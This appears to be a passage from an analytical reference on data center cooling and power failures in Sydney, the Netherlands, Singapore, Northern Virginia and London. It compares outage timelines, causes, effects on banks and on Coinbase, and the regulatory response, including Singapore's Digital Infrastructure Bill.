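The most common figure for the length of the Sydney outage, 46 hours, is misleading because it is too long in some respects and too short in others. Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney* reports that services were offline for "up to 46 hours". Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage* gives a matching period, from 18:41 on 30 August to 16:40 on 1 September, Sydney time.

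Most customers were affected for much less time than that. The figure is counted from the voltage dip, but according to Microsoft's final review, customers were first affected at 10:30 UTC, almost two hours later. The review says the vast majority of services had recovered by 22:40, 12 hours 10 minutes after the first effects. Global-Roam's systems began to fail at about 20:40 Sydney time, and most were working again by 08:24 the next morning, just under 12 hours later, though the outage left some gaps in its data.

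The 46-hour figure is too short for the customers who recovered last. The final review puts full recovery at 20:00 UTC on 3 September, more than four days after the dip, because some services were waiting for storage and databases. Microsoft published its preliminary review, which gives the earlier end time, about a day and a half before full recovery, so it leaves out more than two days of the recovery.

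The affected customers included the airline Jetstar, the accounting-software company MYOB, Bank of Queensland, and ME Bank. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the country's main electricity market, also declared a major incident for its applications in the region. Global-Roam's log records trouble with these applications, not with the electricity supply.

Oracle, like Microsoft, had outages in Sydney that evening. Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle Cloud, NetSuite and Azure face outages in Sydney, Australia* reports that up to 15 Oracle services failed, and that NetSuite, a business-software company Oracle owns, blamed a lightning storm that had affected the chiller plant in its Sydney data center. A customer who kept one copy of a system with Microsoft in Sydney and another with Oracle there could have lost both.

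### The Netherlands: three milliseconds

The Dutch case is smaller, but Google's report (Google Cloud, 2026) describes the equipment more precisely. The fault occurred at 16:24 US Pacific time, the time zone used in the report and here, on 15 July 2026 (01:24 the next morning in the Netherlands). It affected one data center in the zone europe-west4-a and three specialized services: VMware Engine, which runs private clouds built with another company's software; Bare Metal Solution, which rents out whole physical servers; and NetApp Volumes, which provides shared storage.

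Two power feeds, A and B, supplied the hall. A three-millisecond voltage drop tripped the utility breakers on both. Each feed had a backup unit that combined a spinning-mass UPS with a diesel engine. The unit on feed B took over without interruption, but the one on feed A failed because of faulty electrical components.

This should still have been harmless, because the equipment on side A could switch to side B. Two of the three affected rows of racks did so. The third drew more power than its breaker allowed, so the breaker tripped and the whole row lost power, even though its supply was nominally 2N. Google traced this to a "load deployment discrepancy", which seems to mean that the equipment in the row did not match the plan.

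The cooling failed separately. The chiller controller dropped offline during the disturbance, so it never signaled the pumps to restart. The chillers still had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had put a second source of cooling out of use. Google describes the work as "known", so the people in charge were aware that the building was running without its spare cooling.

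Three milliseconds is 15% of one cycle on a European grid, so the dip alone may not have stopped the controller. The controller may have lost power for longer when the breakers tripped and the backup on side A failed. The facility's staff first connected a portable UPS to keep the chiller controllers powered, which fits this explanation. Google doesn't say outright which side fed the controller.

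### Two hours to 44°C, four and a half to a manual restart

The heat affected the network switches first. Some were above 60°C by 17:05, 41 minutes after the dip, and VMware customers began to lose their connections at 17:09. All six NetApp storage clusters shut down automatically at 17:32. The hall reached 44°C at 18:29, when, according to Google, it passed the safe limit for the machines. Eight minutes later, four storage nodes that served the rented physical servers overheated and shut down. Engineers started a general shutdown at about 19:00 and had switched off every machine they could reach by 19:55.

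The Dutch hall warmed slowly for one with no cooling. If it started at 24°C, which is a guess, it warmed by an average of 0.16°C a minute. The example hall at the start of this reference would warm at about 0.5°C a minute even if its racks absorbed as much heat as they could. The Dutch hall may have been lightly loaded, or cold water left in the pipes may have slowed the warming. Engineers had more than two hours before the hall passed the limit, but the shutdown finished almost an hour and a half after that.

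Google has acknowledged that this was late. Its systems reported the loss of power at 16:30 but did not alert engineers to the hall's temperature until 17:44, after the storage clusters had shut down. Google plans to set earlier alarms for rising temperatures and to shut down VMware machines automatically when a hall heats up quickly.

Staff restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual mode, so that they ran without a command from the controller. Sensors recorded falling temperatures by 20:43, and the cooling had fully recovered by 21:05, 4 hours 41 minutes after the dip. Google doesn't say when staff changed the pump setting or why it took so long. The machines were already off by 19:55, so the shutdown may have lowered the temperature as much as the pumps did.

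Staff were also scarce during the recovery. Engineers began restoring the network remotely at 21:56 but could not reach some equipment because the console servers, which give remote access to other machines, were down as well. A technician arrived at 22:40 and had the console servers working half an hour later. Google's list of improvements includes better availability of staff for the rented servers during major failures.

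The storage clusters were back at 23:55. The outage took down 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers, and these were back at 02:36. The last of the rented servers took until 08:42, although only nine customers used them.

Google gives the total outage as 14 hours 55 minutes, from 16:39 to 07:34, but its timeline shows the last servers recovering more than an hour later, which would make the total about 16 hours. The two versions of the report also differ by more than an hour on when the storage clusters' outage ended, with the earlier version giving the later time. These discrepancies are much smaller than the one for Sydney, where the figures are 46 hours and four days.

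### The machines worked, but the restart did not

| | Sydney, 2023 | Netherlands, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare cooling before the dip | Three chillers more than the minimum | None, because of construction |
| Why the pumps stayed off | No run signal from the chillers | Chiller controller offline |
| First effect on customers, after the dip | 1 h 49 min | 15 min |
| General shutdown begins | 2 h 53 min | 2 h 36 min |
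| Temperatures back to normal | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 41 min |
| Most services back | 14 h | 10 h 12 min (two of three services) |
| Last recovery | 4 days 11 h | 16 h 18 min |
| Heat damage to hardware | Storage components damaged, several replaced | None reported |

Both failures happened because the pumps did not get a signal from the chiller's controls. Spare equipment did not help in either case. In Sydney, the voltage dip hit the spare chillers along with the others, and all but one failed to keep running, which is a common-cause failure. In the Netherlands, the operator had removed the spare cooling before the dip.

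More backup power wouldn't obviously have helped in Sydney or the Netherlands. A voltage dip is usually over before a generator can start. Seven of Sydney's chillers restarted on the power they had, and the Dutch chillers had power throughout. The London failure of October 2026 was different because the backup generators never started. Booth, the consultant who commented on Sydney, saw a basic design flaw there and argued that the dip should have triggered backup generators to power the cooling. His other suggestion fits the evidence better. He said operators should test how the whole building responds to an electrical disturbance, including what happens if the chillers don't restart.

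Power disturbances have repeatedly stopped the cooling at Microsoft data centers. In February 2023, half a year before the Sydney outage, a power surge tripped every chiller at one data center in Azure's Southeast Asia region, and Microsoft switched off the servers there, according to the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2023). GeekWire reported that in 2018 a rise in voltage during a lightning storm disabled the cooling at a Microsoft site in Texas despite its surge suppressors. On 5 November 2025, more than two years after Microsoft had fixed its restart software in Sydney, all the cooling units at one of its Dutch data centers went offline. W.Media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* quotes the company as saying that a "thermal event" caused a power sag, which then stopped the cooling. That order of events is odd, and the sag may well have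 come first.

A repair at one site evidently doesn't protect the others. Davis, the Uptime Institute expert, said he had been involved in an incident where spare equipment failed to take over and the water quickly became too warm for the chillers to start. We can't tell from these cases how often a voltage dip leads to an outage, because data centers don't publish anything about the dips they ride through. The storm that stopped one Azure zone in Sydney left the other two working. If an attacker managed to disturb the voltage, the cooling in most buildings would probably restart within minutes, and the accidents are evidence of what happens when it doesn't restart.

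### Why did Sydney lose hardware?

The times the halls took to return to normal temperatures in the two incidents differed by no more than eight minutes. But Microsoft had to replace storage parts and took four days to finish recovering, while Google reported no heat damage and finished the same day.

Higher temperatures in Sydney would be the natural explanation, but the published accounts of Microsoft's reviews don't include a temperature for the halls. Google reported 44°C in the Netherlands, and the peak may have been higher because the cooling returned more than two hours later. Air temperature is a poor guide to damage anyway, since the London hospitals lost their storage in the cooler of their two rooms.

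The timing of the general shutdown doesn't explain the difference either. Google's engineers started theirs only 17 minutes earlier than Microsoft's, counting from the dip, and needed another 55 minutes to complete it. When the storage shut down may matter more. In the Netherlands all six NetApp clusters switched themselves off after 68 minutes, well before the hall reached 44°C. In Sydney the first storage alarms came after 109 minutes, and at least some of the storage was still running when staff began the shutdown an hour later. Disks that are off produce no heat and have no writes to interrupt, which plausibly explains the better outcome in the Netherlands, though two cases with different equipment can't prove it. The four Dutch storage nodes that ran until 18:37 overheated but were working again by 20:52.

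Scale probably contributed as well. To use invented figures, if the heat gave each disk a 0.1% chance of failing, a site with 10,000 disks would lose about ten on average, while one with 500 would have a 61% chance of losing none. Neither company has said how many disks were in the affected halls, but the Sydney outage hit two halls of a general-purpose cloud, while the Dutch one hit three specialized services with a few dozen known customers. Sydney could therefore have suffered more damage even if both sites were equally hot for equally long.

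The difference may also partly reflect what the companies chose to publish. Microsoft described its damaged components because they explained why storage took so long to return. Google had no such delay to explain, and it did not say in its report whether it had replaced any server parts. Google also changed its account of the storage shutdown. During the outage, it told customers that its engineers had "proactively" shut down the NetApp clusters to protect the data. In its final timeline, it said that the clusters had failed and shut down automatically because of the heat.

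## Singapore, October 2023: a wrong valve signal and two banks

On Saturday 14 October 2023, about six weeks after the Sydney outage, a contractor at a data center in Singapore mistakenly sent a signal that closed valves in the chilled-water loop. Some of the halls overheated. DBS and Citibank, which ran their systems there, lost online banking, payments and cash machines, and did not fully restore them until the early hours of Sunday.

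The building belongs to Equinix, a company that rents out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. W.Media's *Major power outage at Equinix SG1 in Singapore* identifies it as SG3. Equinix first told Mothership (2023) only that a "technical issue" had raised the temperature. By Monday it was blaming the chilled-water system, according to Business Today (2023). Data Center Dynamics reported that Equinix eventually said that, during a planned upgrade, a contractor had "incorrectly sent a signal" to close the valves from the buffer tanks.

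### What the closed valves did

A buffer tank is an insulated vessel that holds chilled water between the chillers and the halls. It keeps the water temperature steady when the load changes and supplies cold water while stopped chillers restart. In the 400 kW example hall of Lin and colleagues, 4.9 cubic meters of stored water would cover a twelve-minute restart. Equinix hasn't published the size of its tanks. If the valves close, none of the cold water in the tank reaches the halls.

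The piping determines whether the halls then lose only this reserve or all their cooling. If all the chilled water passes through the tank, closing the valves stops the flow even while the chillers run normally. If the tank sits on a side branch, running chillers can supply the halls without it. Vivek Choudhary and Michael Tan Yong Heng, two academics at Nanyang Technological University, write in *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep* that the closed valves affected the flow of chilled water to the cooling system. That fits the first layout, but also the second if the upgrade had taken the chillers out of use and the tanks were doing the cooling at the time.

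Neither Equinix nor the government has reported a broken chiller, although the government later blamed a "malfunction of the cooling system". If the chillers did stop, the likely reason is the same protection that kept Sydney's chillers off, which prevents a chiller from running without a flow of water. Staff would then have had to reopen the valves and restart the chillers, but not replace anything. Spare chillers would not have helped if their water had to pass through the same valves.

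### How long were the cooling and the banks down?

Equinix hasn't said when the valves closed, how hot the halls became or when the cooling worked again, so nobody outside the company can calculate the plant restoration time. The banks' times are public because members of parliament asked for them. Alvin Tan, a board member of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, answered on 6 November. Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023) reproduces the answer in full.

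| | Cooling | Citibank | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble begins | Not published | Mid-afternoon | Mid-afternoon |
| Recovery begins | Not published | 19:05 | 20:21 |
| Full recovery | Not published | Early hours of 15 October | Early hours of 15 October |

MAS counted failed login attempts at the two banks from 14:54 until 04:47 the next morning, or 13 hours 53 minutes. If both banks' disruptions began at 14:54, Citibank's services started to return after 4 hours 11 minutes and DBS's after 5 hours 27 minutes. According to ZDNET's *Equinix's data center system upgrade results in hours-long disruption at banks*, DBS announced late on Saturday night that its cash machines were working again, while online services were still down.

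These figures give only a rough idea of how long the cooling was out. The banks' systems shut down because of the heat, so the valves must have closed before 14:54, perhaps by only a few minutes. Business Today reported that another customer, the mobile operator redONE, had trouble from 16:30 and was fully back at 01:00. If redONE restarted its own machines in the same building, the cooling had returned by 01:00. Its trouble began later than the banks', which suggests that the halls did not all overheat at once or that some equipment tolerated the heat for longer. The cooling could have been out for one hour or for eight, so quoting the banks' fourteen hours as the length of the cooling outage would be a guess.

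### Why the backup sites did not take over

According to MAS, both banks immediately activated their recovery plans, but neither could fully recover its systems at its backup data center. MAS blamed a "network misconfiguration" at DBS and "connectivity issues" at Citibank, and has not published anything more specific.

Besides working servers and a recent copy of the data, a backup site needs network connections to customers' phones, cash machines, card networks and other banks, and between its own systems. If the network settings still direct traffic to the failed site, or block it from the backup, the bank is offline even though its backup servers are running. Google's engineers produced a similar result in London when they steered traffic away from two zones that were working. The Singapore backups seem to have escaped the original fault, since MAS mentioned no cooling trouble at either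 of them, whereas the London hospitals' two sites overheated on the same day.

The banks had tested their backup sites every year without finding the faults, and MAS didn't explain why. A planned test may move only some systems, or leave the main site running so that connections to it still work. Someone may also change a setting after the last test. If a fault appears at a random time in the year and a test would catch it, it will go unnoticed for six months on average before the next test. There is some support for the second explanation at DBS. After an outage in March, the bank commissioned a review by the consultancy Accenture, which listed change management among the bank's four areas of weakness, according to DBS (2023). But Accenture finished that review in August, and DBS said only that it had checked the findings against the October failure.

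Choudhary and Tan blame Equinix for lacking a plan to activate backup servers quickly. That blame seems misplaced, since the banks were responsible for the backup systems and MAS holds them accountable for those systems. Choudhary and Tan also discuss copying data to a second site in real time, which can slow down each transaction. This would protect recent data, but it wouldn't obviously have shortened the outage, because the reported faults were in the networks.

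### Two and a half million failed transactions

About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions could not go through, an average of 50 per second over the 13 hours 53 minutes. MAS estimated that up to 810,000 login attempts also failed, though a single customer could have made many of them. Members of parliament had asked how many customers the outage affected and what it cost them, but the answer gave neither figure and did not mention any damaged equipment or lost data. DBS reopened branches from 17:30 to 21:30 that Saturday to help people who needed their money.

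Data Center Dynamics also links the failure to problems with Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the game *Call of Duty* in the Philippines, Hong Kong and India. MAS advised the public to have more than one way to pay, and customers who could switch to another provider or to cash were less affected. However, a customer who had followed this advice by opening accounts at DBS and Citibank would have lost access to both at once. Few customers could have known that the two banks rented space in the same building.

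### Penalties for a bank, and later rules for data centers

MAS requires banks to show in tests that they can restore critical systems within four hours. It also limits unplanned downtime for each critical system to four hours in any twelve months. It found that DBS and Citibank had not met its requirements, and ordered them to investigate the causes and report regularly on the availability of their systems.

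MAS treated DBS more harshly than Citibank. From 1 November, it barred DBS for six months from making non-essential IT changes or acquiring new businesses, and stopped it from reducing its branches and cash machines until MAS was satisfied with its progress. MAS said it was tougher on DBS because of the bank's repeated disruptions that year. Fintech News Singapore (2023) lists five, on 29 March, 5 May, 26 September, 14 October and 20 October. Citibank lost service through the same cooling fault and MAS announced no such freeze for it, so the restrictions on DBS don't measure how serious the cooling failure was.

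The most expensive measure dated from May 2023, when MAS made DBS multiply its risk-weighted assets for operational risk by 1.8, which meant holding about S$1.6 billion in extra capital. *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays* (Ang, 2024) reports that MAS let the six-month freeze lapse at the end of April 2024 but kept the capital requirement. DBS set aside S$80 million to make its systems more reliable. It promised to restore its main online services within three hours of a failure, and within two hours by late 2025.

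MAS could not penalize Equinix in the same way, because it does not oversee the companies that banks hire. Singapore has since moved to regulate data centers directly. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, issued voluntary guidelines on resilience for data centers and cloud services. The minister responsible told parliament that voluntary measures could not ensure consistent results, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026).

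Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, about three years after the outage. It requires licenses for large cloud providers, and for data centers that rent out space or provide cloud services if their computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts. License holders must have plans for continuing and recovering operations, and must report certain disruptions to IMDA. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers exceed the law's thresholds, and that fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore.

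The Equinix failure was one reason for the law. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a release from the digital ministry, cites it alongside a 2024 data center fire and a February 2023 power surge that tripped cooling systems, probably the surge at Microsoft's Southeast Asia region. The law explicitly covers power and cooling failures as well as cyberattacks. When it passed, officials were still working out the detailed requirements, so it's too early to say whether operators will have to change how they control contractors' access. The licensing rules on resilience leave out data centers that a company uses only for itself, so a bank's own backup site could fall outside them. Under MAS's rules, the bank is still responsible for making sure that the site works.

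### A mistake as a stand-in for misuse of access

This accident is the one so far that most resembles an insider attack. The contractor was authorized to work there, and the valves closed on a signal that the control system accepted. The accident is good evidence that one wrong command, sent by mistake or on purpose, can stop the cooling in several halls without breaking anything.

The comparison is weaker for the recovery. An honest contractor who notices a mistake can tell staff which command to reverse and help them do it, while an attacker might hide the command or send it again. Staff could then take much longer to find the cause than to reopen a valve. Equinix hasn't said who noticed the closed valves or whether the contractor helped reopen them, so we can't tell from the Singapore case how much time any help saved. The cooling outage after an honest mistake is probably closer to the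 shortest that the same command could cause than to the average.

But the upgrade may have made the mistake more damaging than the same command would be on an ordinary day. Operators often run with less spare equipment during planned work, as the Dutch data center did when construction had disabled its second source of cooling. If the Singapore tanks were on a side branch and carrying the cooling load while the chillers were off, closing the same valves a week later might have gone unnoticed. However, an upgrade also puts people who know the system on site, which should shorten the repair.

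The banks' outage required both the closed valves and a fault at each backup site. Misusing access at Equinix would not have given someone control of the network settings at DBS or the connections at Citibank. If the backups had worked, both banks might have restored service within the four hours that MAS allows, and far fewer transactions would have failed.

The hidden faults in both banks' backup sites suggest that such faults are fairly common, and that an attacker could benefit from them without knowing where they are. If faults are independent and one backup site in ten has one, the chance that two particular banks both have one is 1%. If half of all backup sites have one, the chance is 25%. The sample is skewed, however. Equinix said that the heat affected "some" customers, and any that switched to a backup without trouble would have had no reason to announce it.

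Equinix promised additional audits and a review of its processes, and Choudhary and Tan called for strict controls to prevent a third party from sending a wrong signal. A prompt asking the contractor to confirm a command can catch a mistake, but it won't stop someone who wants the valves closed. Requiring a second person to approve the command would make both mistakes and misuse less likely, as would a controller that keeps the valves open while the halls depend on them, provided the person sending the command can't switch that protection off.

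## Northern Virginia, May 2026: an overheated hall at Amazon Web Services

On the evening of Thursday 7 May 2026, several chillers failed together at an AWS data center in Northern Virginia, and a hall overheated. AWS needed 21.5 hours to restore the cooling to its earlier capacity, more than four times as long as the Sydney and Dutch halls took to return to normal temperatures. Trading stopped for eight hours at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on servers there. As in Singapore, the fullest account of the consequences comes from someone other than the data center's operator.

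### Twenty-one hours to restore the cooling

The data center is in the zone use1-az4, part of AWS's oldest and busiest region. AWS posted fifteen updates on its status page, and the outage tracker Pingoru copied them in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS used Pacific time, but times here are in Virginia time, three hours ahead.

AWS says virtual machines began to fail at 19:20. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) gives the same minute for the failure of the chillers. The two times are unlikely to both be exact, because a hall takes a little while to overheat even with no cooling. The chillers probably failed earlier, so the time from their failure to the shutdown is unknown, and cooling was probably inadequate for slightly more than 21 and a half hours.

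The "loss of power during a thermal event" that AWS reported seems to have been mostly a protective shutdown rather than an electrical fault. AWS explained on Friday morning that servers had shut down automatically when temperatures passed their operating limits.

By 00:12, almost five hours after the first failures, AWS had restored power to some of the affected racks. It switched on others in phases as more cooling became available, since restarting them all at once would have overheated the hall again. AWS had trouble predicting its progress, and in five updates between 06:54 and 19:00 on Friday it said recovery was "several hours" away. The cooling returned to its earlier capacity by 16:50, and most of the remaining machines recovered. When AWS closed the incident at 23:04, nearly 28 hours after it began, a small number of virtual machines and disk volumes still weren't working.

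The region's other zones kept running, though Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had errors beyond the affected zone until about 12:30 on Friday.

### No published cause

AWS has not explained why the cooling failed, and its updates mention only "cooling systems". The detail that several chillers failed comes from a statement by Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, quoted in Payment Expert's *Coinbase’s AWS outage raises uncomfortable infrastructure questions* (2026). Coinbase presumably learned it from AWS. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* raises the possibility that hotter, denser AI servers contributed, but AWS hasn't disclosed what was running in the hall.

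Coinbase expected AWS to publish an "official retrospective", according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. As of July 2026, AWS's public list of reports on its most serious failures had no entry for this one. AWS promises a report when a failure affects a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure, among other criteria, and it may have decided that a failure in one building didn't qualify.

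AWS disclosed more about a similar failure in Tokyo in August 2019, which does have an entry. Within eight hours of the first shutdowns, it blamed a control system failure that had stopped "multiple, redundant cooling systems", according to the notice in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. AWS later explained that a software bug had disabled the control system, according to The Stack (2026). The cooling equipment should then have run at maximum, but in one data center it shut down instead. Some of the PLCs controlling the air handlers had also stopped responding, and staff had to reset them. Even so, the chillers were running again 2 hours 45 minutes after the first servers stopped.

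Staff in Tokyo, Sydney and the Netherlands got the cooling working again within about five hours, and none had to replace a chiller. The much longer repair in Virginia suggests that something there had broken. But AWS said it was taking "measured steps" to restore the cooling safely, so caution may account for some of the time.

AWS published no temperatures for the Virginia hall, and did not say what share of virtual machines stopped, as Google did for London, or how many chillers failed, as Microsoft did for Sydney. Microsoft also explained why its chillers stayed off. The Virginia case is still good evidence that a hall at a leading cloud provider can go most of a day without full cooling, but it is poor evidence about what kind of attack could have the same result. It would indicate the effects of physical sabotage if the chillers broke, or of a cyberattack if only their controls failed.

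### Did the heat damage the servers?

No published evidence establishes that the failure damaged servers, though some articles say it did. That claim may come from an early AWS update, quoted in Network World's *AWS hit by US-East-1 outage after data center thermal event* (2026), about virtual machines and disk volumes on "impacted hardware". "Impacted" can mean either broken or switched off.

EcomCrew reports in *AWS Outage Knocks Out Coinbase, FanDuel After Virginia Data Center Overheats* (2026) that the power loss damaged virtual servers, but these are software and can't be physically damaged. *Coinbase Restores Trading After Two-Hour AWS Outage Hits US-EAST-1 Region* attributes the claim that hardware was damaged to Coinbase. Coinbase doesn't mention damage in its postmortem or in the status updates collected in Pingoru's *Coinbase incident* (2026), though it may have done so elsewhere.

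AWS said that servers shut themselves down to prevent damage, and most machines recovered once the cooling returned. Both are evidence against widespread damage. AWS had also been blunt about damage two months earlier, after the drone strikes on its Gulf sites.

Smaller losses could easily have stayed private. After a power failure in 2019, AWS staff told some customers that damaged servers had made their disk volumes "unrecoverable", according to The Register (2019). In May 2026 AWS said it would contact the last affected customers through their accounts, where outsiders can't see the messages.

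Recovery was slow for at least one company. Confluent, which runs data-streaming services on AWS, still had customers with connection problems on 12 May and did not close the incident until 4 June, according to *Elevated error rates and latency on produce and consume operations* (Confluent, 2026). Broken hardware could explain the delay, but so could software faults or a slow update to the status page. Some parts probably did fail, since a few hours of heat broke storage components in Sydney. Nobody outside AWS knows how many failed, or whether any customer permanently lost data.

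### Three lost servers and no majority

Coinbase's trading depends on a matching engine, a program that pairs buyers' orders with sellers'. The company runs it on five servers, or nodes, which use a method called Raft to agree on every event and its order. An event counts only after a majority of the five have recorded it. This minimum is the quorum:

quorum for 5 nodes = smallest whole number above 5 ÷ 2 = 3

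Any two groups of three nodes out of five share at least one node, so the engine can't approve two conflicting records, such as the sale of the same bitcoin to two buyers. It can lose two nodes and keep trading. If it loses three, the remaining two have to stop even though they work, because the missing three might still be running out of contact and approving trades.

Five nodes protect very well against separate faults. If each were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more would be down together for about five minutes a year. But Coinbase had put all five close together in one building, and three of them went down at 21:29 on 7 May.

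Coinbase chose this arrangement for speed. The nodes have to exchange messages before a trade counts. Zones in an AWS region are at most about 100 km apart, and light in a glass fiber takes about a millisecond to travel that distance and back. Crossing a 100-meter building and back takes about a thousandth of that time. If Coinbase had split the five nodes two, two and one across three zones, at least three would have survived the loss of any one zone, but many trades would have been slower.

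A faster alternative is to keep the five nodes together and have a second set ready in another zone. Coinbase had a "distributed standby", according to a company statement quoted in jmason.ie's *Coinbase MSK outage post-mortem* (2026), but it had no automatic way to switch the matching engine to another zone. In *Reliability fail*, an issue of the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, Gergely accepts the case for running in one place but calls the lack of automatic failover "incredibly amateurish". Gergely worked at Uber in 2016, when it was worth about as much as Coinbase is now, and recalls that it regularly practiced switching to another data center.

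Coinbase's engineers had to rebuild the cluster by hand during the outage. The software needed to find all five nodes at startup, so they first released an emergency change to remove that requirement. They then created new nodes away from the failing group and added them step by step until three of the five were working together. The engine regained its quorum at 00:06, 2 hours 37 minutes after losing it.

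### The messaging backlog

The markets stayed closed for almost four more hours, mainly because of a separate failure in Kafka, the software that carries messages between Coinbase's programs. Kafka keeps copies of each partition of messages on several servers, and if the server leading a partition fails, another should take over. Coinbase rents a version that AWS manages, and says a defect in AWS's control software prevented the takeover. Two Kafka clusters could not accept new messages, which blocked the service that calculates fees. Without fees, Coinbase couldn't quote prices.

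At 03:00, engineers from both companies moved partitions off the failed servers by hand. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) puts more of the blame on Coinbase's design. Coinbase admits that it had spread one cluster across only two zones, which made the failure worse, but says the defect affected three-zone clusters in much the same way. AWS acknowledged delays in its Kafka service at 14:12, just after Coinbase had cleared its backlog, but did not mention a defect.

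The messaging failure may also have started the outage. Trading stopped at 19:48, an hour and 41 minutes before the matching engine lost its quorum, and Coinbase doesn't say why. Blocked fees and quotes would have been enough to stop trading, though other machines in the building may have failed by then.

| Virginia time | Data center | Coinbase |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | First virtual machines fail | |
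| 19:48 | | Nearly all trading stops |
| 21:29 | | Matching engine loses three of five nodes |
| 00:06 | | Quorum restored |
| 00:12 | Power back in some racks | |
| 02:25 | | Customers can cancel orders |
| 03:49 | | Full trading resumes on the exchange |
| 09:53 | | Website and app fully recovered |
| 14:00 | | Message backlog cleared |
| 16:50 | Cooling back to earlier capacity | |
| 23:04 | AWS closes the incident | |

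Reports of the Coinbase outage give different lengths because they measure different periods. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Resumes Trading After Seven-Hour Exchange Outage* (2026) counts from the company's first public notice, more than an hour after trading stopped. Gergely's figure of nearly ten hours is consistent with counting until 05:30, when the website and app returned in limited form.

Coinbase finished recovering almost three hours before AWS finished restoring the cooling. In London and Sydney, most customers waited for the operator to repair the cooling and restart the servers. Coinbase instead moved its matching engine out of the failing group, so the length of its outage depended mostly on how quickly its engineers could rebuild the systems elsewhere. A practiced, automatic switch to another zone might have cut the outage from eight hours to minutes, however long the cooling repair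 took.

### The customers in the hall

More than 150 cloud services reported trouble, according to StatusGator's *AWS outage takes down more than 150 cloud services* (2026). StatusGator, which sells outage monitoring, included some services that blamed an unnamed supplier, so the count is approximate. The effects varied among these services. ScyllaDB (2026), a database company, replaced a few nodes and saw no data loss or effect on customers. MongoDB, another database provider, repaired affected nodes and placed new ones in healthy zones, according to its *AWS Availability Zone use1-az4 in US-EAST-1 Region is Impaired* (2026). KoboToolbox, which humanitarian organizations use to collect data, lost its global service, but its separate European service kept working, Network World reported.

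The failure also affected companies that may have run nothing in the building. Payhawk's customers had more card payments declined because a payment-processing partner depended on AWS. The data provider PolygonIO delivered stale cryptocurrency prices, probably because Coinbase was down.

The harm from an outage of a given length therefore depends on what customers have concentrated in the hall. Losing a virtual machine that is a spare copy may do no harm, while losing three that form the majority of an exchange's matching engine may do a great deal. Gergely estimates that the outage interrupted about $7 billion of financial activity at Coinbase. That looks high, since Gergely's own figure of $5.2 trillion a year comes to about $4.7 billion in eight hours. Not all the interrupted trades were lost, because customers could make some of them later or elsewhere. Still, the sum is very large for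 a fault in one hall, and most of it depended on where Coinbase chose to put its servers.

CME Group, the world's largest derivatives marketplace, shows the same contrast between two cooling failures. In November 2025 a chiller plant failure at a Chicago-area data center run by CyrusOne caused one of CME's longest outages in years. Some firms had to turn away trading and clearing, according to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*. In May 2026 CME's trading platform had problems on the same night as the AWS failure, and SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells database recovery, lists CME among the victims. But Dey, Sophia and colleagues reported that CME told Reuters the AWS outage had not affected it and described its own work that night as essential maintenance. If CME was unaffected, a failure that closed Coinbase for eight hours had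 no effect on a far larger market.

An estimate of the harm from an attack on a hall therefore has to include who uses the hall and where they keep their spare copies. Outsiders rarely know this in advance, and it can change quickly. Coinbase is improving its standby systems in other zones and plans to practice switching to them regularly, so the same cooling failure should harm the company much less next time.

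## London, October 2026: backup generators that never started

At 06:53 on Tuesday 20 October 2026, an underground cable failed and cut power to a Google data center in London. The building had batteries, diesel generators and a spare line from the grid, but the generators never received a command to start. The batteries ran out at 07:00, and one of the three zones in Google's London region lost power. Another zone in the same region had overheated in July 2022.

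In most of the cooling failures, servers kept running for an hour or more while the halls warmed. In London they stopped after seven minutes, before most of Google's engineers knew anything was wrong.

### A live cable behind an open breaker

Google Cloud (2026) describes the electrical fault in enough detail to draw the circuit. Two utility cables, A and B, enter the building. Each ends at a breaker, a large switch that connects the cable to the building when closed and cuts it off when open. Beyond the breakers, either feed can carry the whole load, which makes the supply 2N. A sensor on the street side of each breaker detects whether the cable is live. Two PLCs, one active and one on standby, read these sensors and start the generators if the supply fails.

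On 14 October, six days before the outage, a quarterly generator test revealed problems. Staff opened the breaker on feed B to make repairs, leaving feed A to carry the whole building. Cable B stayed live up to the open breaker, but no power could get past it. The underground fault then cut feed A.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage on the street side | None | Normal |
| Breaker | Closed | Open |
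| Power reaching the building | None | None |
| Feed's status according to the controllers | Lost | Healthy |

The controllers' rule, in simplified form, left out the breakers:

old rule: start the generators if A has no voltage and B has no voltage

corrected rule: start them if A has no voltage or an open breaker, and B has no voltage or an open breaker

Under the old rule, the voltage on cable B was enough to keep the generators off, because the logic treated it as proof that the building had power. The sensor measured the voltage correctly, but the cable was no longer connected to the building.

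Staff on site tried to switch the building to another supply remotely through the PLC, but the PLC blocked the transfer because the same reading made feed B appear live. They couldn't close the breaker on B either, because they had locked it open for the repairs, according to the 27 October version of Google's report. They turned to the spare line, which comes from a different utility connection and needs a manual transfer, with key interlocks to prevent anyone from joining two supplies by accident. Power from the spare line arrived at 07:54, almost an hour after the batteries had run out.

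### Two controllers with the same flaw

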